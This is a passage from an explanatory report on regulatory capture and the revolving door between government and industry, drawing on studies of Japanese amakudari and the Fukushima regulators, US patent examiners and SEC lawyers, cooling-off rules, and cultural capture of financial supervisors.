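Here *a* and *b* describe how the company's shares normally move with the market. The average gain was 1.24 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.1 to 2.6, so it may have been zero. The gain was clearer for former METI officials, at 2.34 percent. Shares rose 2.16 percent when the official became an adviser, manager or executive, but hardly moved when he became a director. This suggests investors expected such officials to help the business but expected little from them as independent supervisors. The help need not be improper, since someone who knows the regulations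 well is also useful. But most of the businesspeople and officials Incerti interviewed thought the former officials were valuable for their connections rather than their technical or managerial skill.

Nonprofits also gained from hiring former officials. The Japan Forest Foundation hired 41 officials from the agriculture ministry between 2009 and 2019 and received 305 contracts from the ministry, worth over 2.5 billion yen. Incerti used data on about 25,000 contracts and subsidies to compare nonprofits that gained or lost former officials as directors with nonprofits that had no such change. He estimates that having a former official as a director added about 50 million yen to the value of contracts negotiated without competitive bidding.

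He found no effect when he counted only officials who joined a nonprofit straight from their ministry. He suggests this is because influential officials wait out a cooling-off period before joining, or because only directors are senior enough to matter.

Incerti also checked whether the first digits of the contract values followed Benford's Law, which holds that in many natural sets of numbers, about 30 percent begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent begin with 9. Contracts from competitive bidding fitted this pattern closely, while negotiated contracts at nonprofits with former officials did not fit it at all. Price fixing could explain the mismatch, but so could standard contract sizes, so it is a reason to investigate rather than proof of wrongdoing.

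The ministries' own gain is harder to demonstrate. Nonprofits that depend on ministry contracts hire lower-ranking officials. If companies alone drove amakudari, these officials would probably struggle to find work, because they have little influence. This fits Incerti's argument that ministries create jobs to keep their promise to recruits. He did not test whether the promise attracts better applicants, although officials told him it was one of the few ways left to compete with finance and technology companies.

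Asai, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2021), in *Regulatory capture in public procurement*, reached a similar conclusion about companies that bid for government work. They followed the same contractors over time and found signs that the companies gave former officials jobs in exchange for more contracts. These exchanges seemed to involve the officials' organisation as a whole, rather than separate private deals between one official and one company.

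Both studies measure money that the government gave out, not inspectors' decisions about whether to punish companies. They show that former officials are worth hiring, but not how far the hope of a job affects officials' decisions while in office. Studies of American patent examiners and securities lawyers test that more directly.

### Embedded autonomy

Close ties between officials and industry may also have helped make Japan rich. The sociologist Peter Evans, whose survey with James Rauch linked merit recruitment to better government, made the best-known case for such ties in *Embedded Autonomy* (1995). He studied how Brazil, India and South Korea built computer industries, and treated postwar Japan as a leading example of a state that successfully developed its economy.

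Autonomy, in Evans's sense, comes from hiring on merit and offering long careers. Officials who expect to spend their careers together in one service become loyal to it and its goals, so a company cannot easily buy them off one at a time. But officials who keep to themselves do not know what companies can do and cannot get companies to carry out a plan. They also need to be embedded, meaning that they deal regularly with business to exchange information and renegotiate policy. In Japan, some of these dealings took place through amakudari and through councils where officials and executives discussed policy.

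Evans thought officials need close ties to industry to make informed policy, and a cohesive civil service to keep those ties from leading to capture. This answers Weber's worry that business will always know more than the bureaucracy, because former colleagues inside companies can tell officials what is going on. Evans's argument also suggests that banning contact with industry would make oversight worse.

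The argument depends on officials being able to refuse a company that performs badly. Incerti's results cast some doubt on this, because the companies that hired officials had weaker returns and then received more government loans. However, his data begin decades after Japan's rapid growth, and the same ties may have worked differently during the growth years. Evans himself expected success to strain the arrangement, because companies need the state less as they grow stronger.

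Developing an industry is also different from policing it. A ministry that wants more steel or computers wants roughly what the companies want, and information passes between them easily. A safety regulator often has to make companies spend money they would rather not spend. Evans's evidence is mostly about development, so it offers limited support for the idea that close ties help with oversight.

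### Nuclear regulation before Fukushima

The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) promoted nuclear power and also contained the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which regulated the reactors. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the electricity at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO) Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down.

NAIIC, an independent commission set up by Japan's parliament, reported in 2012 that the Fukushima disaster was man-made. It found that TEPCO and its regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. Regulators had also told plant operators that they did not need to prepare for a long blackout because one was unlikely, then asked the operators to write the justification for this. The commission got the evidence only after using its legal power to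 demand it.

NISA had asked TEPCO to check its plants against earthquake guidelines revised in 2006. TEPCO made only limited improvements because it saw reactor shutdowns as a business risk, according to *TEPCO, NISA's dilly-dallying caused 'man-made disaster'*, a news report on the commission's findings. The commission concluded that collusion between NISA and TEPCO had delayed safety measures, and that the regulator and the company had in effect exchanged roles.

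*Lessons From Fukushima* compares four inquiries into the accident and describes deep mistrust among the people who set them up, each of whom suspected that the others would be biased. Yet the inquiries broadly agreed that regulation had been weak, which makes it less likely that the Diet's commission was simply looking for someone to blame.

The case is strong evidence that merit recruitment alone does not prevent capture, because NISA belonged to one of Japan's most selective ministries and its officials were permanent and salaried. The case is weaker evidence about why those officials yielded to the industry. Brookings' *Preventing Nuclear Meltdown* distinguishes three causes of regulatory failure (too few resources, poor management and expertise, and capture) and notes that they often occur together.

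Lack of expertise was part of the problem. METI moved officials between posts as generalists, so a person could arrive at NISA knowing little about reactors and leave before learning much more. NAIIC found that TEPCO used its greater knowledge to delay or weaken regulation, much as Weber would have predicted. The ministry's own interests also mattered, because a NISA official who forced a reactor to close would have damaged his ministry's energy policy. NAIIC's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, wrote in his foreword to the report that a Japanese bureaucrat's first duty was "to defend the interests of his organization."

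Amakudari probably made all this worse, and Incerti lists the Diet's report among those that blamed it for the disaster. But the clearest findings are about what the regulators knew and failed to do, not whether a particular official held back in the hope of a job. Even if such jobs had been banned, NISA would still have been part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it would still have had less expertise than TEPCO.

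NAIIC therefore recommended that a new regulator be independent of the operators, politicians and other parts of the government. In September 2012, Japan replaced the old regulators with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which was outside METI. Kurokawa later argued, in an article he co-wrote, that the underlying failure was in governance, not engineering, and that there had been little progress in fixing it.

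The new authority also takes in staff on secondment from companies it regulates. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), which campaigns against nuclear power, complained fifteen years after the accident that some of these people work in the licensing department and hold meetings with regulated companies. The secondments may help close the gap in expertise that hampered NISA, but these staff remain employees of the companies that lent them, which makes the authority somewhat less independent.

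### The 2007 reform

Japanese politicians had been promising to end amakudari for years before the accident. Jones (2014), in *Amakudari and Japanese Law*, describes a long battle between politicians and bureaucrats over the practice, and adds that some politicians may mainly have wanted voters to see them fighting. According to an article from the Tokyo Foundation, a policy research institute, governments repeatedly tightened the rules over about 20 years with little success.

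The most important change was a 2007 revision of the National Public Service Act, which took effect in 2008 and targeted the ministries' part in the system. Officials could still retire into industry, but serving officials could no longer help place a colleague or former colleague in a job, and former officials could not ask their old workplace for favors. The law also set up a commission to watch for violations and required the public reports that Incerti later used.

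Education ministry officials got around the ban with help from a retired colleague. In March 2017 the ministry's final report on its own conduct identified 62 illegal acts. Forty involved Kazuo Shimanuki, who had worked in the ministry's personnel division before retiring in 2009. The ban covered serving officials, so a retiree was a convenient middleman, but the serving officials who worked with him still broke the law. *Ending “Amakudari” Descent from Heaven at Last?*, an article on nippon.com, describes collusion over jobs as standard practice at the ministry. The ministry's punishments led to the resignation or suspension of 43 officials, including the vice-minister. According to the Tokyo Foundation, some officials also appear to have conspired to mislead the government's panel on re-employment.

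The commission did catch a ministry in this scandal, but only after years of violations. Incerti's figures all come from after the reform took effect, so they cannot be used to measure how much it reduced amakudari. They do show that a large system remained, with more than 12,000 moves in eleven years. Anyone can look up an official's first job after leaving government, but the records are spread over thousands of files in different formats and omit later jobs.

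The pressure that sustained the system has also persisted. In a 2022 government survey, officials in their twenties and thirties who wanted to leave most often cited low pay and the wish for a job with better career prospects. Since 2023 Japan has been raising the normal retirement age for its civil servants from 60 to a planned 65 by 2031. If amakudari mainly makes up for early retirement, fewer lower-ranking officials should need a second job as the age rises. But companies will still have reason to hire senior officials from METI and the Ministry of Finance, whose connections seem to bring in the loans.

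## US patent examiners and securities lawyers: what the prospect of a private job does to decisions

For a few kinds of official, US records show both who made a decision and where that person worked next, so researchers can test whether hoping for a private job changes how officials decide cases while still in office. Patent examiners were more generous to the law firms that later hired them. But government lawyers who brought cases over misleading company accounts and then joined private firms were, on most measures, at least as tough as the colleagues who stayed.

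### Two ways to earn a job offer

Suppose an official can decide a case leniently or strictly, and a private employer might later offer her a job. Leniency pays if

(chance of an offer if lenient − chance if strict) × pay gap > chance of detection × cost of detection

Suppose an inspector could earn $60,000 a year more in industry and would expect to work there for five years, for a total gain of $300,000. If leniency raises her chance of a job offer from 10 to 15 percent, it is worth 0.05 × $300,000 = $15,000 to her. If there is a 2 percent chance that her superiors will detect the favour, and detection would cost her $200,000 in lost earnings, the expected penalty is $4,000. Leniency therefore leaves her $11,000 better off on average.

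If employers instead want people who have proved they can apply the rules well, strictness gives her the 15 percent chance and leniency only 10 percent. Leniency would then cost her $15,000 in lost prospects on top of the $4,000 expected penalty. The private salary is the same in both cases, but a larger one would make her more lenient in the first and stricter in the second.

Stigler's theory of capture suggests that employers reward leniency. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) summarises the reasons two economists gave in 1995 to expect the opposite. In Che's model, officials can build up either technical expertise or connections. If companies hire them for their expertise, officials have a reason to master the job, and so they enforce the rules more aggressively. Salant suggested that officials may also enforce aggressively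 to show future employers how competent they are.

A cooling-off period weakens the incentives for both leniency and strictness. If the inspector had to wait a year before taking the job, the pay gap would shrink to $240,000. The reward for leniency would fall from $15,000 to $12,000, still well above the expected penalty. If employers wanted skill, the same wait would cut her reward for being strict by a fifth.

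### Patent examiners and their future employers

The US Patent and Trademark Office employs thousands of examiners, who decide whether an invention deserves a patent and how much the patent should cover. They need a degree in the subject they examine, and most join straight from university. Their salaries follow the standard federal pay scale, with bonuses that rarely exceed 10 percent. In 2024 an examiner with two years' experience earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney at a private firm could start at up to $160,000.

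Most inventors hire a law firm to write the patent application and argue with the examiner. These firms like to recruit former examiners and mention them in their advertising. The cover sheet on the patent office's letters names the law firm and the examiner, but not the company that employs the inventor. An examiner therefore knows which possible employer will benefit from a favorable decision, and the firm knows which examiner made it. A supervisor must approve each decision, but busy supervisors mostly do so as a formality.

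Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked just over a million applications from late 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later employed those examiners. The office granted 63 percent of the applications. Examiners who later left to become patent agents or attorneys had handled 7 percent. The main comparison was

grant = examiner effect + firm effect + year effect + β × (firm later hires this examiner) + error

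As in the customs study, the effects remove lasting differences, here between generous and strict examiners and between firms with stronger and weaker applications. β measures how much more often an examiner granted patents to a future employer than those differences would predict. It was 8.5 percentage points, or about 12.6 percent more grants. Versions with fewer controls gave estimates of up to 17.6 percent. The office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist unit, so examiners could not pick easy cases from firms they liked.

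This could still happen without anyone seeking a favour. A firm might offer a job to an examiner who had happened to approve its applications, or an examiner might receive several excellent applications from one firm and decide to work there. Tabakovic and Wollmann ran three checks on this:

- They set aside the firms that hired each examiner and looked at other firms in the same postal district, where the examiner might also have hoped to work. Examiners granted these neighbours about 5 percentage points more patents.
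- They compared good and bad years for jobs. The extra generosity toward future employers averaged 16 points in years of strong private job growth and 7.4 points in weak years.
- They looked up where examiners had studied, since people often take jobs near their old university. Examiners who later left for private firms granted more patents to firms near theirs. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern.

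The last check is especially useful because the examiners chose their universities before they decided any applications. A firm's gratitude for past decisions therefore cannot explain why examiners favoured the area where they had studied. Loyalty to that area might explain it, but then the examiners who stayed at the patent office should have shown the same favouritism.

The patents also looked weaker. Patents cite the earlier patents they build on, so economists use citation counts as a rough measure of quality. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations. They also tended to be broader. Examiners usually make applicants narrow a patent by adding qualifying words, about 65 to the shortest independent claim, but future employers had to add roughly 12 to 14 fewer. The word counts come from text data that contain errors, so the citations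 are better evidence.

The patents these examiners granted to other firms received 6 to 9 percent more citations than their colleagues' patents did, so they were not simply bad at the job. Their skill also helps explain why a law firm would want to hire an examiner who had been easy on it. In a brief for the Cato Institute, Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that an examiner can display skill while granting a patent, much as an academic reviewer can identify a paper's weaknesses and then recommend it anyway.

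The study gives strong evidence that the prospect of a job made examiners lenient but does not show that anyone made a deal. Wollmann told Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, that he did not imagine firms calling new examiners to promise them jobs. He thought it more likely that examiners learn from those around them to keep their future careers in mind.

### Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission

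The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices American financial markets. Its lawyers can sue a company that publishes misleading accounts, and many later join law firms that defend such companies. deHaan and colleagues traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 of these civil cases between 1990 and 2007. When the data collection ended, 58 percent still worked at the SEC, 31 percent had left for private law firms and 11 percent had gone elsewhere.

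The study measured toughness in three ways: how much money the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case to the Department of Justice for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive personally. Charging a chief executive antagonises someone influential, who will probably fight harder than the company would. The study did not count wins, because 93 percent of cases were settled, and a settlement can mean either that the lawyer was weak or that the company feared the lawyer.

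Lawyers who left for private firms had collected more money than the others in cases where the SEC won damages, but they did not differ on the other two measures. DeHaan and colleagues found a clearer pattern when they compared the firms these lawyers joined. Those who joined firms that specialised more in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher on all three measures. Compared with lawyers who joined a firm of middling specialisation, those who joined one at the 75th percentile had collected 28 percent more in damages, and their cases were 6.8 percent more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4 percent more likely to include a charge against the chief executive. Che and Salant would predict this, since a specialist firm has the most use for an expert in SEC enforcement.

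The pattern may also arise because the best lawyers win the largest penalties and get the best jobs, whatever their incentives. deHaan and colleagues controlled for lawyers' education, experience and likelihood of leaving, and the results held. Those are crude measures of talent, so ability may still explain part of the pattern. Whether ability or incentives explain it matters less for the public than for the theory, because the SEC got tough enforcement from these lawyers either way.

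However, among lawyers who went to specialist firms, those who worked in Washington or joined firms with many former SEC staff were more lenient on some measures. Lawyers in Washington had better access to the commission's senior officials. A firm with many former SEC staff may also value connections, or may already have the technical knowledge it needs. Under the model, such employers are more likely to reward a friendly official than a formidable one. But the effect did not appear on every measure, so it is only weak evidence that what an employer wants can reverse the incentive.

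The larger weakness is that the study covers only cases in which the SEC had already decided to sue. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could do so more quietly by dropping an investigation, and the SEC does not publish the names of those it investigated but never charged. deHaan and colleagues tried to address this by looking at cases with heavy press coverage, which would have been hard to drop. They found no difference, but the test is indirect. deHaan also told Chicago Booth that ambitious lawyers might have chosen the cases that were easiest to win. The accounting scholar Hayes's *Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes”* (2015) called the study creative but judged its limitations "too great to allow for meaningful conclusions."

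That seems too harsh, because the study is evidence against the simple claim that lawyers who plan to leave go easy on everyone, though it doesn't show whether they go easy on particular firms. The patent study compared how the same examiner treated a future employer and other applicants, while the SEC study mainly compared lawyers with one another. A lawyer could build a reputation for toughness in most cases and still do an occasional favour for the firm she hoped to join.

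Something similar happens at credit rating agencies, the private companies that judge how likely borrowers are to repay. The economist Elisabeth Kempf followed 245 analysts at one of them, Moody's. Emery and Faccio report in *Exposing The Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* that investment banks tended to hire the more accurate of these analysts, but that an analyst who had been lenient toward a particular bank was also more likely to get a job there. Rating agencies have to keep their customers' trust, so the result may not fully apply to government, but it does show that both predictions can be right about the same group of people.

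### US federal rules on later employment

Congress passed its first conflict-of-interest rule of this kind in 1872 and the basis of the present law in 1962. It added cooling-off periods for senior officials in 1978 and extended the period for the most senior officials to two years in 2007. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments* describes the main restrictions, which are in section 207 of the federal criminal code.

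| Who | What they may not do after leaving | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Any executive branch employee | Represent someone else before the government in a specific case they worked on personally and substantially | For life |
| Any executive branch employee | Do the same in specific cases that fell under their official responsibility | Two years |
| Employees who worked on certain trade or treaty negotiations | Help others with those negotiations | One year |
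| Senior officials | Contact their former agency on someone else's behalf to seek official action | One year |
| Very senior officials | Do the same, or contact certain high-ranking officials anywhere in the executive branch | Two years |
| Senior and very senior officials | Represent or advise a foreign government or political party | One year |

Most of these rules restrict what former officials do in a new job rather than which jobs they take, although senior bank examiners are also barred for a year from working for a bank they recently oversaw. A senior SEC lawyer may resign and, the next day, join a firm that defends companies against the SEC. For a year she may not write to the SEC or sit in on meetings with its staff for a client, but she may advise her new colleagues on what to say in those meetings.

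Congress kept the rules narrow partly because it worried about recruitment. In 1977 a Senate committee said the government should avoid even the appearance of favouritism, but warned that very strict rules would make it harder to attract and keep able people. The committee had little evidence about the size of either effect. Researchers were later able to find some evidence because of an accident in how the law defines a senior official.

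### Staying just below the pay threshold

For most federal employees, seniority under section 207 depends on pay. The one-year cooling-off period applies to those whose basic salary is at least 86.5 percent of a particular rate for top appointees, a threshold of $172,400 in 2021. Employees paid less than that could lobby former colleagues as soon as they left, subject to the restrictions on specific cases.

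Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, used about 22 million annual pay records from 2004 to 2021 to see whether employees avoided the threshold. If nobody cared about the cooling-off period, the number of people at each salary should change smoothly as pay rises past it. If some people turned down raises to avoid it, there should be too many just below the line and too few just above, a pattern that economists call bunching. They drew a smooth curve through each agency's salaries away from the threshold, allowed for the usual clusters at the top of pay grades, and calculated

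share avoiding the threshold = 1 − (employees found just above it ÷ employees expected there)

If an agency should have 100 people in that range and has 51, the share is 49 percent.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues found significant bunching just below the threshold in 33 of the 166 agencies they tested, including the SEC and other financial regulators. In those 33, an average of about 49 percent of the employees who would otherwise have earned slightly more than the threshold stayed below it, and those who gave up the most sacrificed around $6,400 a year. Because the figure covers only those employees, the paper overstates the result when it describes nearly half of the agencies' staff as responding to the revolving door. The response was large among the senior staff who faced the choice, but only 4.3 percent of employees in those agencies were ever within $5,000 below the threshold.

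The SEC provides the most convincing evidence that employees were avoiding the cooling-off period rather than something else about that salary. Its staff were exempt from the restriction from 2003 until April 2014. They did not bunch below the salary threshold during those years, but began to after the exemption ended. When Kalmenovitz and colleagues repeated the test across the government at an invented threshold $20,000 lower, they found bunching in only two agencies.

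Compared with others in a similar pay range, these employees had received more promotions and larger bonuses, but their promotions and raises slowed as they neared the line. They were also more likely to leave government. Those who left were more than twice as likely as average to become lobbyists, although very few did. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found that congressional staff also clustered below the salary that triggers their own one-year lobbying ban, which Congress introduced in 2007.

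Some officials will clearly give up salary to protect a future job, but it is harder to establish whether they will also enforce the law less strictly. Kalmenovitz and colleagues compared SEC enforcement lawyers within $5,000 of the threshold, before and after 2014. Once the restriction applied, lawyers just above the threshold brought more cases relative to those just below it, and more of their cases were contested or involved fraud. The restriction had made private jobs less valuable to the lawyers above the threshold, so the result is consistent with the view that the hope of such a job encourages leniency.

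However, the lawyers could choose which side of the line to be on, and the share below it rose from 64 percent before the change to 94 percent afterwards. The few who stayed above it probably cared least about a private career, and they may always have been keener prosecutors. The result is therefore weaker evidence than the bunching. It also does not overturn the earlier SEC study, which covered different years and compared how tough the lawyers were once a case had begun, not how many cases they brought.

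Agencies where staff bunched also had more freedom from elected politicians. They were more likely, for example, to write rules without White House review or to take companies to court without going through the Department of Justice. Companies also spent more on lobbying them. Kalmenovitz and colleagues do not claim that independence caused the bunching. But an official with the power to act alone is more valuable to an industry, so protecting an agency from political superiors may leave it more exposed to influence from the companies it oversees.

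### What restrictions cost in recruitment

Kalmenovitz and colleagues fitted a model to the pay records to estimate the effects of other rules. Lengthening the cooling-off period to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5 percent and the number of people willing to work for the government by 0.13 percent. Abolishing it would increase leniency by 1.7 percent and the number of people willing to work for the government by 0.2 percent. The effects are small partly because employees can avoid the restriction by staying below the threshold.

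In a ProMarket summary of the work, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao also describe doubling the chance that an agency catches and reprimands a lenient official. In the model, this halves leniency but reduces the supply of recruits by 4.1 percent, since part of the appeal of a government job is that it can lead to a better-paid one. For each percentage point of leniency removed, the agency loses about 0.08 percent of recruits with better detection, compared with about 0.26 percent with a longer cooling-off period.

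These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The model estimates leniency from how much salary people sacrificed, not from their decisions. It also estimates how many people would apply, but not how good they would be. An agency that needs rare and expensive skills, such as one that evaluates AI models, could lose the few applicants it most wants while the total hardly changes. The comparison between the two policies is more useful than the exact numbers, and it is consistent with the simple model above, in which leniency was still profitable after a one-year wait.

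### State laws on utility and insurance regulators

American states adopted revolving-door laws at different times, so researchers can compare states with and without them. *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) uses data from 1960 to 1996 to study the commissioners who set electricity prices. If commissioners had been keeping prices high in the hope of jobs at electricity companies, prices should have fallen when a law made those jobs harder to get. The laws covered large parts of each state's workforce and hardly ever mentioned utilities, so states probably did not pass them because of electricity prices.

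Prices for industrial customers did fall relative to those in other states, but the effect faded after three or four years. Households and shops, which make up most customers, saw no change. Law and Long suggest that the laws weakened the electricity companies' influence and allowed large industrial customers, who are also well organised, to have more. They attribute the fading to the need to let companies recover rising costs eventually. Commissioners in states with these laws were less likely to work in the private sector afterwards, so the laws did restrict later careers. But these commissioners also served shorter terms, which may have left the commissions with less experience.

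Research on state insurance commissioners is more favourable to restrictions. Between 2000 and 2018, 38 percent of commissioners went to work in the insurance industry when their terms ended. Emery and Faccio report that the economist Ana-Maria Tenekedjieva found these commissioners had been more lenient in their financial oversight beforehand, and that laws restricting such moves made oversight stricter. Restrictions may have had a clearer effect on insurance because electricity prices depend on fuel costs and customer pressure as well as on the commissioner. Policyholders rarely notice an insurer's weak finances until something goes wrong, so a commissioner who overlooks the problem may meet less resistance. No study has compared the two industries directly.

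Emery and Faccio's results help show how long a restriction should last. They examined the careers of about 420,000 people in top corporate positions and the government contracts their companies received. After a company hired an official who had left an agency within the past two years, its yearly chance of a contract from that agency was at least 74 percent higher than several years earlier. Hiring someone who had left longer ago made no difference. This suggests that an official's contacts and inside knowledge lose most of their commercial value in about two years. They also cost the public money while they last, since companies were more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts after hiring a former official, and the price increases were larger.

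### Officials who arrive from industry

Cooling-off periods apply to officials who leave, but those who arrive from industry may bring loyalties with them. Among the SEC trial lawyers, deHaan and colleagues found no consistent difference between those who had come from private law firms and the rest, although they knew the lawyers' backgrounds for only 195 pairings of lawyer and case.

More recent research on the SEC staff who review company filings did find a bias among reviewers from industry. According to Texas McCombs' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, the bias fades over several years as their old professional identity weakens. The researchers, Kubic, Silva and Toynbee, warn that restrictions of a year or two mostly cover direct ties to a former employer, while loyalties can last longer and extend beyond that employer. A long public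 career may therefore help independence more than a short posting does.

Agency heads show a different pattern. *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024) followed the careers of people who led 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. About 69 percent had worked in the private sector before their appointment, and 64 percent went there afterwards. Agencies led by people who had moved between the sectors brought 53 percent more enforcement actions a year, imposed nearly six times as much in total penalties, and wrote more rules. An updated summary, *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025), reports the same pattern.

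This is hard to reconcile with the idea that industry experience makes regulators passive. But presidents choose most agency heads, and a president who wants vigorous enforcement may pick an experienced executive or lawyer. A few very large cases can also make up most of the total penalties. And the findings concern political appointees, so they are weak evidence about the career officials below them.

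Duchin and Wang also found that these leaders' agencies were about 45 to 60 percent more likely to produce rules of above-average complexity. They suggest that some officials build up what economists call bureaucratic capital, the knowledge and contacts that companies need to cope with complicated rules. An official who helps write such a rule can later charge companies to explain it. Tough enforcement therefore doesn't prove that an official is independent, because she may still be serving her own career at the public's expense.

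### When a future job makes officials lenient

Patent examiners and SEC lawyers are both recruited on merit and paid a salary, so these features alone don't determine whether the prospect of a private job makes officials more or less strict. Three differences between the jobs fit the evidence better.

Patent examiners and SEC lawyers differ in how much they can decide alone. A patent examiner decides almost alone, so a favour is easy to grant and hard to detect. An SEC lawyer works on a case with a team, and the outcome becomes part of a public court record. If SEC lawyers do favour future employers, they could do so most easily before a case begins, when nobody outside the SEC can see their decisions.

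The two jobs also differ in who sees good work. A large penalty or a charge against a chief executive makes the news, and every firm that defends companies against the SEC learns who was responsible. A patent examiner who carefully rejects a weak claim impresses few people besides the firm that wanted the patent. Strictness can help an official get a private job only if potential employers see it and can tell that it took skill.

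The effect of a prospective job also depends on the employer. Specialist law firms seem to have wanted SEC lawyers who knew enforcement thoroughly, and they hired people with tough records. The signs of leniency appeared in Washington and at firms with many former SEC staff, where connections were probably worth more. Connections also seemed to be the main attraction for the Japanese companies in Incerti's study. It also matters whether the employer has business before the official. A patent firm files one application after another and gains from each grant, while a law firm may hire an SEC lawyer it has never faced in court.

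A single ban on later employment would treat these different cases alike. In a 2025 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the law professor Asaf Eckstein and two co-authors argue that restrictions should vary with the agency, the official's seniority and the new job. They examined 6,430 directors and executives of the largest American companies and found that 7.7 percent had worked in government, with big differences between agencies. The patent and SEC studies suggest that safeguards should also depend on how visible officials' work is. If one official can quietly do a favour for a likely employer, the agency can assign cases at random, have a second person check decisions properly and bar officials from handling that employer's cases once they start looking for a job. A long cooling-off period may mainly take away a reason to do the job well when officials earn their reputations in public.

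## Inspectors stationed at US banks and nuclear plants: familiarity and rotation

Patent examiners and SEC lawyers work in government offices and know a company mainly through its documents, but some other American officials work inside the companies they oversee. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Bank Regulation* notes that certain large banks may have examiners on site continuously, and at the biggest ones a team from the regulator works in the bank's building. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, keeps inspectors at every operating plant. These officials are paid by the government, but they work among the people they oversee for years at a time.

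Stationing inspectors on site partly addresses Weber's point that business knows its own field better than officials do. An examiner down the hall from the traders can ask them what a transaction is for, and an inspector who walks through a plant every morning notices when something has changed. But the same closeness can weaken an official's independence even if nobody offers her a job. She depends on the company for most of what she knows, and she may come to see its problems the way its managers do. She also has to keep working with those managers after accusing them of something.

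Regulators often move inspectors to another site after a few years to limit how close they become to the company they inspect. Whether this helps depends on which part of that closeness is harmful.

### Cultural capture

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the law professor James Kwak (2014) describes how an industry can win over its regulators without bribes, job offers or better arguments. He begins with Barbara Smiley, a Californian who sued Citibank in 1992 over credit card late fees that she said broke state law. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main regulator of national banks, proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under federal law, that left Citibank bound only by the rules of South Dakota, where it had put its card business. Twenty-five states supported Smiley, but the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank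 won.

Although this looks like capture, the regulator had a respectable argument that a bank may be able to lend more cheaply if it does not have to follow fifty sets of fee rules. Kwak thinks much of the deregulation before the 2008 financial crisis was similar. Reasonable people disagreed about it at the time, so the crisis alone does not prove that officials betrayed the public. Kwak asks why the agencies so often chose the position the banks preferred when several were defensible.

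He argues that officials more readily accept the views of people they see as their own kind, look up to or know. He calls these mechanisms identity, status and relationships, and supports each with experiments from psychology and economics.

When researchers sorted people into arbitrary groups, participants gave more money to members of their own group and punished them less. Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although the army had formed the platoons at random. Kwak saw the same tendency among bank examiners. In 2010, staff from the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited a large financial institution, where an executive mistook another regulator's employee for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the employee told him.

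Status influences people even when it is irrelevant to the decision. In one experiment, the organisers labelled some players "stars", supposedly for their trivia quiz scores but really almost at random, and those players received better offers in a bargaining game. Before the financial crisis, bankers had wealth, glamour and the support of famous economists. A regulator who could not follow the mathematics of a new risk model had to choose between an old rule that everyone knew was crude and a theory that Nobel laureates supported.

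To illustrate the influence of relationships, Kwak cites a study of supermarket cashiers. A cashier's speed depended on how fast the colleagues directly behind her worked, because they could see her. This held only if their shifts overlapped often. At the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, an employee in Lake Charles, Louisiana, said that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms and grown up in the same towns as the crews. Officials may also want to avoid constant arguments at work.

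Rotation should affect these mechanisms differently. An examiner who moves from Goldman Sachs to Citigroup leaves behind the people she knows at Goldman, so they lose some of their influence over her. However, she still works among bankers, may still think of herself as one of them, and earns much less than they do. In Lake Charles, moving an inspector to the next platform would not even have separated him from his friends.

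Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most where issues are technical, because officials who cannot settle a question on its merits rely on people they trust. He also expects companies to use it more when the law prevents bribery and similar favours. He thinks it is harder to undo than bribery, because an official who sides with an industry for money would switch sides for a better offer, while one who has absorbed its outlook may not know why she believes what she does.

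The evidence for Kwak's argument is weak. His experiments involved students, soldiers and cashiers rather than regulators, and in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) he conceded that he could not isolate the effect, since every regulatory decision has many possible causes. Elected presidents also appointed people who had favoured deregulation long before they met any bankers in office. Kwak contrasts financial regulators with staff at the Environmental Protection Agency, who often join to protect the environment and so have a loyalty that competes with any they feel towards industry. If he is right, a strong professional identity should protect officials who work close to an industry from its influence.

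### A survey of Dutch financial supervisors

Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, tested this idea on supervisors in the Netherlands, about half of whom come from the financial industry. Both worked at the Dutch central bank, which checks the financial health of banks, insurers and pension funds. They sent an anonymous questionnaire to all supervisory staff there and at the authority that polices financial firms' conduct, and analysed 254 replies. The average respondent had been a supervisor for about six years and had previously spent 4.9 years in the industry.

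Respondents rated their agreement with a set of statements from 1 to 7. Six statements measured how far they identified with the financial sector, for example whether criticism of it felt like a personal insult and whether they said "we" when they talked about it. Four measured how far they identified with their profession as supervisors. Respondents also estimated how their boss would rate their job performance on matters such as completing assigned duties. The average scores were 3.2 for identification with the sector, 4.5 for identification with the profession and 6.1 for performance.

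Supervisors who had spent longer in the industry identified with it more, though the difference was small. An extra 6.4 years there went with about a fifth of a point more on the seven-point scale. Those who identified more with the sector reported slightly worse performance, but this depended on how they felt about their own profession. With every variable measured in standard deviations from its average, the estimates imply

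change in performance for each unit of sector identification = −0.20 + 0.17 × professional identification

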